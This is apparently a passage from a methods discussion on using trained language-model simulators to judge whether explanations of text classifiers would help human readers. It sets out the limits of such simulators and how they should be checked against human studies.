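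Simulators can also help researchers eliminate weak explanations, if they are trained for the purpose. If a model trained on 1,000 examples predicts no better with an explanation than without it, the explanation probably contains little that people could use. An improvement is weaker evidence that the explanation would help people, because they may not notice or remember what the model found. If a language model hasn't been trained for this task, even a lack of improvement is hard to interpret, because the model may have judged the text without using the explanation.

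Simulators can't yet replace people for measuring how much an explanation helps. The 20 learning examples stay in the simulator's prompt throughout the test, while people have to remember what they studied. A simulator that reads scores as text also avoids the errors people make when they judge shades of colour. These differences affect some explanation formats more than others, so they could change which format appears to help most.

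Before relying on a simulator, a researcher would need to give a sample of people the same questions under the same rules, and check that explanations help people and the simulator by similar amounts. High accuracy isn't enough, because the simulator could reach it without using the explanations. Neither Poché and colleagues nor Hong and Roth, in their study of words and sentences, tested people, and Hong and Roth call the match with human readers an open question. The "robot" study included people, but its different answer rules prevent a direct comparison.

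None of these studies compared important words with uncertain words. Researchers could use a simulator to compare them cheaply on both the label question and the deletion question. The results would help them choose texts and estimate sample sizes for a human study, which would still be needed to show which kind of word helps people more.
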